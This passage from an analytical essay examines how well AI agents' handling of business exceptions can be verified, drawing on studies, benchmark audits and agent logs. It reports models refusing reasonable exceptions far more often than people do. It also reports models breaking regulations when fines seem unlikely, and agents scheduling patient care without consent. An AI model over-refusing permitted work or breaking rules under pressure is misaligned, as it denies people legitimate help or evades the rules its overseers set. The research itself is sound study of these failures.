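When they had finished, 92% of orders had no exceptions left. The other 8%, about 8,000 orders a year, still contained a mistake that someone found later, mostly in manufacturing, for example when a plant couldn't build a part. The rest of the mistakes reached customers, who might receive a product late or find that it didn't work.

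This is strong evidence that exceptions can be common and still have a right answer. However, the 92% figure accounts only for mistakes that somebody eventually found. A plant will report that it can't build a part, but a customer whose order arrived later because a less important one was filled first would probably never know. Strong and Miller also looked for exceptions that were likely to have routine solutions, so they counted only types that were common or took more than five minutes per order. We therefore can't tell from their study how many one-off problems the company had.

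### Rules that only experienced staff knew

Requests for priority treatment fit the claim much better. The company's official policy was to treat all customers equally and process orders as they arrived, but another policy let up to 10% of orders jump the queue. Order processors chose which ones based on the customer, the value of the order and past experience with the salesperson making the request. Some customers were on an unwritten list of important accounts. New employees had to ask colleagues for this kind of information, which helps explain why experts processed 1.5 times as many orders.

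An outside reviewer who compared these decisions with the official policy would have marked many of them as violations, but a colleague who knew the list could have checked them in seconds. The decisions were hard to verify only for people who didn't know the list, and an AI agent in the same job wouldn't have known it either. Experience could also go out of date, as when staff kept making special checks on orders from one sales region after its management had changed and the problem had disappeared.

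Practice differed from policy in other ways:

- Sales contracts ruled out changes within 30 days of delivery, but customers could simply refuse the delivery, so the company made the changes anyway.
- The sales department was supposed to submit only complete orders, but salespeople with revenue targets sent incomplete ones, and the factory had reason to start on them when it had no backlog.

Managers had built the official rules into the software. This made exceptions slower to handle without making them rarer.

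Strong and Miller explain these exceptions by conflicting goals. Salespeople wanted faster delivery for their own customers, the factory wanted steady production, and management wanted to treat customers equally. The researchers considered all these goals reasonable, so no decision about which customers should jump the queue would be acceptable to everyone. The 10% cap was a compromise. Anyone could check whether the company had exceeded it, but that wouldn't show whether the right customers had received priority.

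The company was also introducing more capable software to choose plants. It handled about 98% of orders for mid-range products but only 80% for large products, which were complex and sold in small numbers. People chose the plants for the other 20% of large-product orders, some of which may have been unique. Today a company might give these orders to an AI agent. They would be rare, complex and hard to write rules for, but the company would still discover a wrong choice when the plant couldn't build the part.

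### Many exceptions, few of each kind

*Exceptions in Business Processes in Relation to Operational Performance* supports the idea that exceptions are common as a group, but each one is rare. The researchers analysed nearly 70,000 cases from five organisations, including loan applications and citizens' appeals to a city council. They grouped cases by outcome, treated the most common route to each outcome as normal, and counted every other route as an exception. More than 40,000 cases contained an exception, but 98.5% of the routes each accounted for less than 1% of the cases.

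The researchers could identify unexpected exceptions at the two companies whose written process models they had, and these were much more common at one than the other. At a consumer electronics manufacturer, 29 unexpected routes, averaging about three cases each, accounted for roughly 2% of 4,014 requests to change a product. At Volvo, more than 2,100 unexpected routes, averaging about two cases each, accounted for more than half of the 7,554 incidents in the log. A single figure for how often companies face unexpected cases would therefore mean little.

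A rare route in Volvo's log doesn't necessarily involve a rare decision, even though the log looks like the long tail that worries critics of AI agents. Two incidents with the same underlying problem are counted as taking different routes if one goes back to an earlier team once and the other goes back twice. Some unexpected routes were also among the ten most common in their process, so the company could have written procedures for them.

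The researchers measured how long cases took, not whether staff decided them correctly. Unexpected exceptions took longer than expected ones, perhaps because staff had no ready answer, but slow replies from customers can also delay a case. They also heard about employees who had skipped a mandatory booking step to meet a deadline and keep customers happy, and saw others whose shortcuts did harm. Someone would have to look into each case to tell the helpful shortcuts from the harmful ones.

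### When software robots fail

Many companies automate office work with robotic process automation, software that follows a fixed script to click and type as a person would. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a script can fail because a button has moved or a form field has been renamed. These exceptions don't make the result any harder to check, because a person who finds the moved button can confirm the result as before.

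*Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (2024) describes a hospital and a large business-to-business company that each took more than a year to launch a pilot of this technology. Accuracy started at around 60% and peaked at 95%, and neither organisation expanded its use. The paper also cites an estimate that about 94% of hospitals' claims submissions and 76% of their checks on patients' insurance involve manual labour. These figures include routine work that nobody has automated, so they aren't exception rates. There is usually a definite answer to whether a patient has valid insurance.

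An agent's ability to adapt to website changes helps little while the website stays the same. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed script with an agent at a Brazilian breast clinic. Both downloaded scan reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's website twice, a week apart.

The script made the right decision for 98.9% of the scans and documents listed on the site, compared with 96.5% for the agent. The script was also about 13 times faster and cost $0.03 per report instead of $0.19. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older and inexpensive model, so a newer one might be more accurate.

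This gives companies a financial reason to use scripts for stable, routine work and agents for the rest, as the claim implies. But the rest may still be easy to verify. If the laboratory had redesigned its website, the clinic would have had more reason to use the agent, but staff could still have checked its work by comparing the downloaded reports with a list of patients.

### Experiments on when to break a rule

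The torn shirt and the flour that costs a cent too much come from experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues. They tested 303 people recruited online in the United States and 13 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Each of the ten scenarios had a rule and six versions of an exception to it. The price of the flour, for instance, ranged from $10.01 to $25. Other scenarios involved a loan application, a late essay, and a driver at a red light who sees someone ahead who needs help.

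Each participant answered one randomly chosen version of every scenario and explained their decision. People's answers depended on how far the request departed from the rule. Most would deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius, but 90.6% refused when the customer lived 15 miles outside it.

The models mostly refused in both situations. OpenAI's models as a group refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

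The researchers also asked some models to apply an ethical theory, which made little difference. When they told GPT-4o to judge by consequences, it refused to buy the flour for $10.01 because the friend might be upset. When they told it to judge by duty, it refused because it had a duty to follow the friend's instructions. A reviewer might find either explanation reasonable, even though most people would have bought the flour.

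### What prompting and training changed

Asking a model to reason step by step helped only slightly. Across the 60 versions, the refusal rates of the small model GPT-4o mini differed from people's by an average of 45.3 percentage points without this instruction and 40.6 points with it. Training on people's answers helped much more:

| Training | GPT-4o: average difference from people | Gemini 2.5 Flash: average difference from people |
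|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 points | 37.4 points |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 points | 16.2 points |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 points | 21.9 points |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 points | 15.8 points |

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. Their results support this for GPT-4o, but Gemini did slightly better without the explanations. The rows also aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI's training service rejected the data from at least half of the scenarios, and GPT-4o learnt from 303 yes-or-no answers per scenario but only 50 explanations. Unexpectedly, Gemini came closer to people's refusal rates on unfamiliar scenarios than on those it had trained on, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

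The researchers checked whether the trained models had simply learnt to approve more requests. The models had not, because their refusals, like people's, also depended on how serious the exception was.

In a follow-up study, *From Literal to Liberal*, Khan (2025) tested a method that needs only a prompt. The prompt tells the model to separate the user's goal from the rule, decide whether the rule is a strict limit or a flexible guideline, and compare the consequences of following and breaking it. With this prompt, GPT-4o gave the intended answer in 19 of 20 scenarios, compared with 16 when Khan simply asked the question and 15 when he asked it to think step by step. The improvement over simply asking was therefore three scenarios, and Khan chose the intended answers himself.

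In the one scenario where the prompt failed, a user asked a home assistant to turn off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. The reference answer was to comply, but the model refused. Khan then argued that refusing was more desirable. If he was right, the reference answer was wrong, and he realised this only after the model disagreed with it.

### People's choices as the standard

These experiments on exceptions measure agreement with human judgement, which may itself be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow rules more closely than their participants did. They also say that strictness may be better when an exception would have serious legal consequences. Most participants would have given food stamps to a family whose income was one dollar too high, but a real welfare officer might have no authority to do that.

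Even as a record of what ordinary people think, the answers are imprecise. Only about 50 people saw each version, so a figure such as the 72.7% who would accept the torn shirt has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

Some results also look odd. Participants rejected a university applicant with a test score of 690 more often than one with 490, and refused an essay that was half an hour late more often than one that was four and a half hours late. These reversals may be due to chance, but a model trained to match the answers could still learn them.

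People also break rules for bad reasons, which is a bigger problem. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) contains 1,200 business scenarios in which the decision maker can follow a rule, break it or ask a superior. In one, a major client will leave unless the company builds it a special feature, which company rules forbid. Different versions add pressures such as private approval from an executive or a bonus for keeping the client. Seven people answered each scenario.

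Advanced models mostly followed the same patterns as people, except when breaking the rule would benefit the decision maker personally. People were more willing to break it for a bonus or promotion, while models strongly tended to keep it. Training a model to match people in these cases would make it less trustworthy.

Professionals can also be wrong when the law is clear. *HireWatch* (2026) gave hiring decisions to 18 models and to human resources professionals with hiring or interviewing experience. The professionals' rate of legal violations was 1.20% when they saw only the job duties, but 11.63% when they also saw a company policy memo that put pressure on them. With the memo, half of the models did worse than the professionals. A strong instruction to comply with the law reduced the professionals' rate to 1.89%. Employment law made these errors detectable. Using the professionals' choices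 as the reference answers would have counted the violations as correct.

### Newer models can be too strict or too lax

Not all models from 2026 refuse exceptions as consistently as the older ones did. In *Prompt Carefully*, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) had four models play rock-paper-scissors and choose between two opponents in each round. One opponent gave them a 70% chance of winning for the first 40 rounds, and then the opponents swapped odds. All four models tended somewhat to keep following a rule from the prompt after conditions had changed. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 were almost completely rigid, while Claude Opus 4.5 remained flexible.

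Other models give up rules too easily. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to recommend a supplier of printer toner. A state regulation required a supplier with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified one charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When told only that the regulation required certification, ten of the models complied every time. When also told that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the same as the saving, Gemini 3 Flash complied only 34% of the time.

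Models also often stopped following the rule when a manager authorised an exception or an employee mentioned a tight budget. Across the experiments, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. But in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the regulation appeared in the model's reasoning, so a reviewer who read the reasoning could easily have noticed the problem.

An agent also has to work out who is allowed to make an exception. *LLM Agents Do Not Reliably Follow Company Policies* (Notes by Lex) describes a test in which agents had to follow company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. In one task, a vice-president emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately, but the handbook requires written authorisation from one of two other people. The best configuration, which used Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of trials. Surge AI, which created the test, sells environments of this kind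 and so has a commercial interest in showing that agents need them. The dismissal decision is one that anyone with the handbook could check.

Where the rule appears can also matter. In an example from *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. The small model Gemma 4 12B refused to pay even after six further prompts when the user had stated the rule, but paid after the second prompt when the rule was in an internal document. It used a procedure meant only for payments that the bank had returned, a restriction it had just quoted.

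*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that arrange care for patients, found a similar gap between reading a rule and following it. In 76% of runs, the agents read the instructions on when to obtain consent, but even then they often didn't follow them. Some scheduled care without the patient's permission.

None of these studies used the same tasks as the 2025 experiments, so they don't show whether newer models would buy the flour. But they show that an agent's mistakes on exceptions can be easy to verify. The toner purchase, the dismissal and the grant payment each broke a written rule, and a reviewer who knew the rule could have spotted the violation.

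### Exceptions with no agreed answer

For other exceptions, even knowing all the rules and facts doesn't settle the answer. *The AIs' Philosophy of Contract* asked models whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity arises and they can fully compensate the other side. Given the same facts, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. A company that used only GPT-5 would always get the same advice and might not realise that the question was open.

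A model's consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that people agree. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on difficult legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers generally matched people's fairly well, but they varied less and appeared to favour governments and companies more. If people were split over a customer's complaint against a company, a model might answer in the company's favour almost every time.

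When several answers are defensible, irrelevant details can also influence the decision. In the ambiguous return requests that Borkakoty and colleagues wrote, simulated customers with extraverted or neurotic personalities got slightly better results, while agreeable ones did slightly worse. The agent's assigned personality had a clearer effect. All four models refused more requests when told to be direct than when told to be very helpful. A retailer that changed its agent's tone might therefore unknowingly change who gets a refund.

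Management can settle some of these cases by choosing a rule, but the manufacturer Strong and Miller studied already had an official rule for the order of the queue, and its staff kept making exceptions because the departments still wanted different things. At most 10% of orders were supposed to receive priority, and some of those requests were probably easy to decide. Strong and Miller didn't report how many were disputed, so even this detailed study doesn't show how often there was no agreed answer.

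## Reference answers for rare cases

A company can lack a usable reference answer for three reasons. It may have seen too few cases to measure how often its agent is wrong, the answer on record may be wrong, or there may be no single right answer. A larger sample solves the first problem and careful review can solve the second, but neither helps when informed people who know the same facts still disagree.

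### Too few cases

Suppose an auditor picks 200 of the imaginary retailer's 10,000 monthly refund requests at random and finds that every decision was right. Because 5% of requests are exceptions, the sample will contain about 10 exceptions and 190 routine requests.

Finding no errors doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

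upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives an upper bound on the error rate of 1.6% for the 190 routine requests but 26% for the 10 exceptions. The agent could therefore be getting up to 130 of its 500 exceptions wrong every month. The bound for all 200 requests together is 1.5%, which allows 150 mistakes in 10,000 requests, and nearly all of them could be on exceptions.

The auditor can do much better with the same number of checks by choosing more exceptions on purpose:

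| Exceptions checked | Routine requests checked | Upper bound for exceptions | Upper bound for routine requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 170 | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| 60 | 140 | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 150 | 50 | 2.0% | 5.8% |

An auditor who oversamples exceptions can't simply average the results. If 10 of 100 exceptions and 1 of 100 routine requests were wrong, 5.5% of the sample would be wrong, but the error rate across all requests would be about 1.5% (5% × 10% + 95% × 1%), because exceptions are one request in 20.

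In *AgentEval*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested agents that did customer service, data analysis and document processing. About 20% of their 450 test cases were edge cases. During a four-month pilot, one change improved the document agent's average results by 2 percentage points but made it 11 points worse at handling long documents, a decline that only the edge-case tests detected.

Choosing more exceptions helps less if they are all different. If the 500 exceptions fell into 100 kinds with five cases each, a sample of 100 would include about one case of each kind. One correct decision gives an upper bound of 95% on the error rate for that kind, so the auditor would learn almost nothing about it. The auditor could group kinds that need the same skill, such as dividing the price of a set, but would then be assuming that the agent is equally good at every kind in the group.

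### Self-driving cars

Fatal crashes are so rare that it is hard to measure how safe self-driving cars are. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the same reasoning as in the refund audit, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

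Fleets have grown much larger since then. By September 2025, Waymo's robotaxis had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. At the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, that distance would lead to 1.4 deaths on average, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 25% chance of recording none. Deaths alone were therefore too rare to show whether the fleet was safer than human drivers.

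Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so researchers can get an answer sooner by counting them. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Waymo reports a reduction of about 90% over the 127 million miles. This approach assumes that a car that avoids serious injuries also avoids deaths, which is likely but might not hold for some unusual type of crash.

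Crashes are rare but easy to recognise. They cause visible damage, other people usually witness them, and American regulators require companies to report serious ones, so nobody has to search through millions of uneventful journeys to find them. An overpaid refund causes no visible damage, and the customer has no reason to mention it. Rarity alone therefore doesn't make decisions hard to verify, although collecting enough cases can take a long time.

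Crash data show how safe a fleet is overall, but they don't verify each decision. A car might overtake dangerously and hit nothing, and it can be hard to tell who was at fault in a crash. A company deciding only whether to expand its service may not need to verify each decision.

### How wrong reference answers distort results

The audit calculation assumed that the auditor could always tell whether a decision was right. If some of the reference answers are wrong, good and bad agents become harder to tell apart.

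Suppose that every decision is either to pay or to refuse, and that a share r of the reference answers is wrong. An agent with a true error rate of e disagrees with the reference answer in two situations: when only the agent is wrong, and when only the reference answer is wrong. If the two make their mistakes independently, then

apparent error rate = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = r + e(1 − 2r)

If 15% of the reference answers are wrong, an agent that errs 5% of the time appears to err 18.5% of the time, and one that errs 10% of the time appears to err 22% of the time. The second agent makes twice as many mistakes but looks only about a fifth worse. More than three-quarters of the better agent's apparent mistakes are mistakes in the reference answers. An auditor would also need about five times as many cases to tell the two agents apart, so wrong reference answers are most harmful where cases are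 scarce.

The result is worse if the agent makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the reference answers, perhaps because it learnt from their decisions. When both are wrong about a yes-or-no decision, they agree, so the agent's mistake is counted as a correct answer.

| Agent's true error rate | Apparent rate if mistakes are independent | Apparent rate if the reference answers contain all the agent's mistakes |
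|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 22% | 5% |

In the last column, the worse agent looks twice as good as the better one. Adding more cases wouldn't correct this, because it would only make the estimate of the wrong figure more precise.

### Wrong answers in tests of rule-following

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks in which AI systems apply written rules to individual cases, much as a refund agent does. In one benchmark, the task is to calculate how much tax someone owes. One step on the tax form is to subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the reference answers didn't change negative results to zero, which made 27 of the 300 answers wrong.

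Xiao and Cai corrected those answers and rescored the existing responses. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 went from 209 correct answers to 224, and Google's Gemma 4 31B from 195 to 220, which narrowed the gap from 14 cases to 4. The wrong reference answers happened to be in cases where Gemma did better than Haiku. If they had been spread independently of the models' mistakes, correcting them should have widened the gap. Haiku also lost credit for one answer, which had matched the old reference answer only because of a different mistake.

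The scoring can be wrong even when the reference answers are right. In another tax benchmark, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. It also rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero. After Xiao and Cai fixed both faults, each model's accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

An office benchmark had the opposite fault. An agent had to tell three managers what their equipment would cost and whether their budgets would cover it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies with the expected totals but the wrong conclusion about every budget, and the scoring program gave these replies full marks.

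Each of these cases had a clear right answer that anyone with the rules could work out. Reference answers can therefore be wrong even for decisions that are easy to check, because nobody has checked them.

### Audits of expert-level and coding benchmarks

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed every question with help from AI models. They approved 668 (27%) as released, corrected 1,143, and couldn't settle whether the other 689 were valid. Some of the corrected questions had a faulty explanation but a correct answer, so those errors hadn't affected models' scores.

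The experts could settle answers more easily in some subjects than in others. Among mathematics questions that failed the initial review, they judged about 60% of the answers right and 37% wrong. In engineering and the humanities, they were uncertain about roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers, partly because the researchers were cautious and chose not to attempt repairs in subjects without firm standards.

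Coding benchmarks use tests in place of a conventional answer key. SWE-bench gives an agent a real problem from a software project and runs hidden tests on its solution. If the tests require something the task didn't mention, correct work fails. In one example from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), the instructions called for the name of an application's folder. Two agents therefore reported "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample".

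OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a 2024 effort to remove such tasks. Professional developers checked for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that 500 of 1,699 tasks passed. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI reports that it later examined 138 of the 500 and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It had picked tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, so that figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty.

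Audits of the 731 public tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, reached very different totals:

- OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, an automated check put the figure at 27.4% and human reviewers at 34.1%.
- A project that started from publicly reported problems revised 102 tasks, or 14%.
- Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 tasks, or 66%. About half of these had faults in the scoring set-up or computing environment rather than in what the task asked for.

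Most of the difference comes from what each audit looked for and counted as a fault. To check each repair to the instructions, Dan and colleagues had a second engineer solve the task from the revised text alone, without the original solution. They kept the repair only if the new solution passed the hidden tests. The retailer could similarly give a manager the facts of an old refund request without the recorded decision. This would be expensive for small refunds, since the engineers spent 404 hours on 200 suspect tasks, about two hours each.

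Tests can also be too lenient. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes a project that added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified. The stricter tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted from 30 leading entries, and all 30 changed rank. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the software's maintainers reviewed agents' solutions that had passed the tests and would not have accepted many of them.

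Faulty tests also affect training. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks used to train such agents and judged that the tests for 1,091 of them (48%) rejected a correct alternative solution. AI models did the audit, but they had to write an alternative and run the tests on it before they could call a task faulty. An agent trained on these tasks would sometimes receive no reward for a correct solution.

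### Whether harder questions have more wrong answers

In the audit of *Humanity's Last Exam*, seven models scored between 8% and 20% on the questions whose wording or answer the experts later changed, compared with 20% to 40% on the whole exam. These scores predate the corrections, and they were low partly because the reference answers were wrong. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that harder questions have more faulty answers.

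After the corrections, the same models scored between 43% and 52% on these questions, compared with 29% to 48% on the whole corrected exam. The faulty questions had therefore looked harder than they were. The comparison isn't perfect, because undecided questions may have lowered the scores on the whole exam. AI models also suggested some of the corrections, which may have favoured answers that models tend to give.

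*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* can't answer the question either, because OpenAI examined only tasks that its model often failed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used a similar method on three statistics exams, reviewing multiple-choice questions that at most one AI model had answered correctly. It found two wrong answers in the answer key, both in a high school exam with 25 such questions, and none in an introductory university exam with 40 or a doctoral exam with eight. These numbers are far too small to show that easier exams have more errors, but they don't support the idea that harder exams do.

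None of these audits compared rare cases with common ones, which is necessary to test the claim. There is some reason to expect worse reference answers for rare cases. If the retailer records a wrong answer for torn shirts, staff will probably notice when the next few arrive, but a wrong answer for three suitcases sold as a set may remain for years.

### How often experts agree

Some cases have no reference answer that everyone would accept, often because people's goals conflict, as with the priority orders at Strong and Miller's manufacturer. Asking several qualified people to judge the same case independently can help identify such cases.

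Guo and colleagues had nine experts rate the individual steps that agents took, from 1 to 5. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.79, and 0.74 on which step had caused a failure. Guo and colleagues don't report this agreement separately for typical and edge cases, so the study doesn't show whether experts disagree more about unusual cases.

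It does give separate figures for typical and edge cases on how well an AI judge agreed with the experts. Kappa was 0.83 on typical cases and 0.87 on edge cases, so the judge did no worse on them. However, only about 30 of the 150 cases in this comparison were edge cases, and the difference may be due to chance.

Agreement varied more with the quality of the agent's work. The AI judge's kappa with the experts was 0.87 on steps that the experts rated 4 or 5, 0.76 on those rated 1 or 2, and 0.69 on those rated 3. Some of this comes from the scale, because a judge can rate a 3 too high or too low but can only rate a 5 too low. Even so, a rare case isn't always harder to judge than a common one.

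How often people agree also depends on the type of question. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators labelled 1,500 items in each of seven tasks, with five people judging each item. On a similar measure of agreement, they scored 0.84 when sorting bills into 31 categories but only 0.39 on a yes-or-no question about the privacy of medical information, even though they had detailed guidelines that the researchers had clarified after a trial run.

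In *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), human annotators judged how agents behaved in risky situations, such as a request to shut down equipment in a hospital. The annotators agreed 89% of the time on whether the agent's action was safe, but only 64% of the time on how well its reasoning recognised the risk. The higher agreement on actions is encouraging for companies that mainly need to check what an agent did.

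### When a policy allows several answers

Even a written policy can allow more than one answer. Xiao and Cai describe 200 fraud investigations from the benchmark SOP-Bench. For medium-risk cases, the default under the policy is to suspend the account, but the investigator may give a warning instead. The reference answers for these cases contain 50 suspensions and 39 warnings. An agent that always followed the default would score at most 161 out of 200, even though it never broke the policy.

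The benchmark could count both answers as correct, but its scores would then not distinguish good discretion from bad. An agent that warned every medium-risk customer would get full marks, even for customers whom any sensible investigator would have suspended.

For another set of 200 cases in the same benchmark, users pointed out that nine reference answers contradicted the written rule and two more involved ties. The maintainers kept the answers and rewrote the rule, and all 200 answers then matched it. They called this a clarification, and the new rule may have been what they meant from the start, but an agent that had correctly followed the earlier rule would have lost marks. A company can likewise make its records consistent by changing its policy to fit past decisions, whether or not those decisions were good.

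Conflicting reference answers for the same case are a clearer sign of a problem. In a benchmark for detecting policy violations, Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of identical cases with conflicting labels. Any system that gave identical cases the same answer would disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels in the benchmark's main test set. Xiao and Cai don't say which labels are right, because the case descriptions may leave out facts that the original labels depended on.

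### What happens when tests leave out disputed cases

Benchmark designers often remove ambiguity, as Yao and colleagues did when they rewrote customers' requests until each had one correct result. This makes scores easier to interpret but removes the cases that critics of AI agents worry about most.

Suppose the retailer builds a test from its 500 monthly exceptions, of which 350 are easy to verify and 150 are hard. Two managers decide each case independently, and the test includes only the cases they agree on. If they agree on 95% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones, the test will contain about 333 easy cases and 75 hard ones. Hard cases make up 30% of the exceptions but only 18% of the test, so the agent will probably score higher on the test than in its everyday work.

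The 75 hard cases that remain may not have reliable answers either. If the managers could only guess whether to pay or refuse, they would still agree half the time by luck, and those agreements would become reference answers. Asking a third manager and requiring all three to agree would reduce the lucky agreements to about 38, but would also exclude more cases on which the managers had good reasons to disagree.

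Shang and colleagues compared the safety verdicts of a panel of five AI judges with those of people. The panel's majority matched the human verdict 79% of the time overall, and 97% of the time when all five judges agreed. The sample deliberately included cases that had divided the judges, so agreement with people might ordinarily be higher than 79%. But publishing only the figure for unanimous cases would make the judges look far more reliable than they were on the rest. Shang and colleagues' main results leave out outputs on which the judges reached no majority.

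Other benchmarks keep disputed cases but score them as if the experts had agreed. For *HEART-Bench* (2026), three experts independently chose the most likely and reasonable decision for a fictional character in each of 176 scenarios. All three chose the reference answer in 157 scenarios (89%), and two of the three chose it in the other 19, where a fourth expert then approved it. An AI model that chose the dissenting expert's answer would be marked wrong.

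Ke and colleagues are more lenient and accept any label that at least two of the five annotators chose. With only two possible labels, both count as correct when the annotators split 3–2, so the AI system can't be wrong on the items that divided people most. But Ke and colleagues also measure how closely its answers agree with those of all five annotators.

A retailer could instead keep disputed cases in a separate test and record which decisions its managers consider defensible, along with their reasons. Even if nobody can say whether $40 or $80 is the right refund for one broken suitcase, the test could still catch an agent that refunds the full $240 and lets the customer keep the other two, which no manager would do.

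## What logs show about unusual decisions

When a case has no reference answer, a reviewer can still use a good log to examine how the agent reached its decision. If the claim is right, logs should be weaker for exceptions than for routine cases. That may not be so, because software can record an unusual case as fully as an ordinary one. But even a complete log may not show whether the decision was right.

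### Actions, information and reasons

A log may record what the agent did, what it knew at the time, and why it acted. In the suitcase case, the agent made the $80 payment. The information it had included the customer's messages, her photograph of the wheel, and the retailer's prices that day. The reason it gave was that one suitcase is a third of the set.

Missing information can make a good decision look wrong. Suppose the agent had refunded $40, based on a price of $200 for the other two suitcases, and the retailer later cut that price to $180. A manager who repeated the calculation with the new price would get $60 and might mark the refund as a mistake.

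A record of actions may also fail to show what they achieved. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) studied agents that configure computer networks, each controlling a single router. In 32 of 45 runs, the network ended up as the operator intended. The commands and the routers' immediate replies could not confirm any of these successes, because a router can accept a command without the rest of the network responding as planned. When the researchers' system also took new readings from the routers afterwards, its verdict matched a separate evaluator's in all 45 runs.

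### Why agents may leave fuller records than people

People often settle exceptions by telephone or from memory. At the manufacturer Strong and Miller studied, for example, order processors relied on an unwritten list of important customers. An agent receives its facts as text, images or data, which the company can store automatically. Its log could therefore be more complete than the previous employee's records, especially for unusual cases. This is an inference from how agents work, since none of the studies discussed here measured it.

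The advantage also depends on which records the company keeps. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examined 45 sessions that one developer held with a coding agent, which produced 102,233 records in less than six months. A monitoring tool that read only about two megabytes of each session would have missed 48.1% of the data. A tool that recorded edits when the agent requested them would have included 40 edits that never took effect, or 1.1% of the 3,548 requested.

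Companies also have reasons to store less. In 16 of the 45 sessions, the logs contained text that looked like passwords or access keys. Soei, the recording system that Khan and Kumar K S built, therefore leaves out messages, commands and file contents. Its records are safer to keep and hard to alter without being noticed. A reviewer who had only those records could see that the agent read a file, but not what the file contained or what the agent concluded from it.

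Even with a complete log, a reviewer could not tell whether the suitcase refund was the right amount, because the log would not show what amount was fair or include any unwritten policy that nobody had given the agent.

### Finding the mistake in a long log

In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science students examined failed runs of agents that fixed software, planned trips and used websites. In each run, the students had to find the earliest serious mistake that the agent never corrected, and this typically took 30 to 40 minutes. The 1,140 runs in the finished collection averaged 156 steps.

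In one run, an agent planning a trip used the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected a different error in the budget but left the room price unchanged. The log contained everything needed to find the mistake, but a reader who started at the end would first have seen a budget that seemed to have passed several checks.

When two students examined the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of comparisons. They agreed on which part of the system was responsible 66.1% of the time. Two experts resolved the disagreements, and the researchers dropped 60 of 1,200 runs, some because the cause remained ambiguous. The best of six automated methods found the agreed step in 24.1% of runs.

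These figures measure disagreement about where a mistake began. The students already knew that every run had failed. A manager auditing refunds wouldn't know which refunds to investigate, so she would have to find the bad decisions before looking for their causes.

Shorter logs also take time to read. *MAADBench* (2026) reports that labelling 184 runs, averaging only 22 steps each, for an earlier collection took 84.3 person-hours, or about 27 minutes per run. At that rate, reading the logs of all 500 monthly exceptions at the refund desk would take about 229 hours, more than one full-time employee works in a month. Many refund logs would be simpler, but the time required helps explain why a company might store complete logs that nobody reads.

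### Measuring agreement with kappa

Kappa, the scale that Guo and colleagues used for their experts' ratings, corrects for agreement by chance as follows:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

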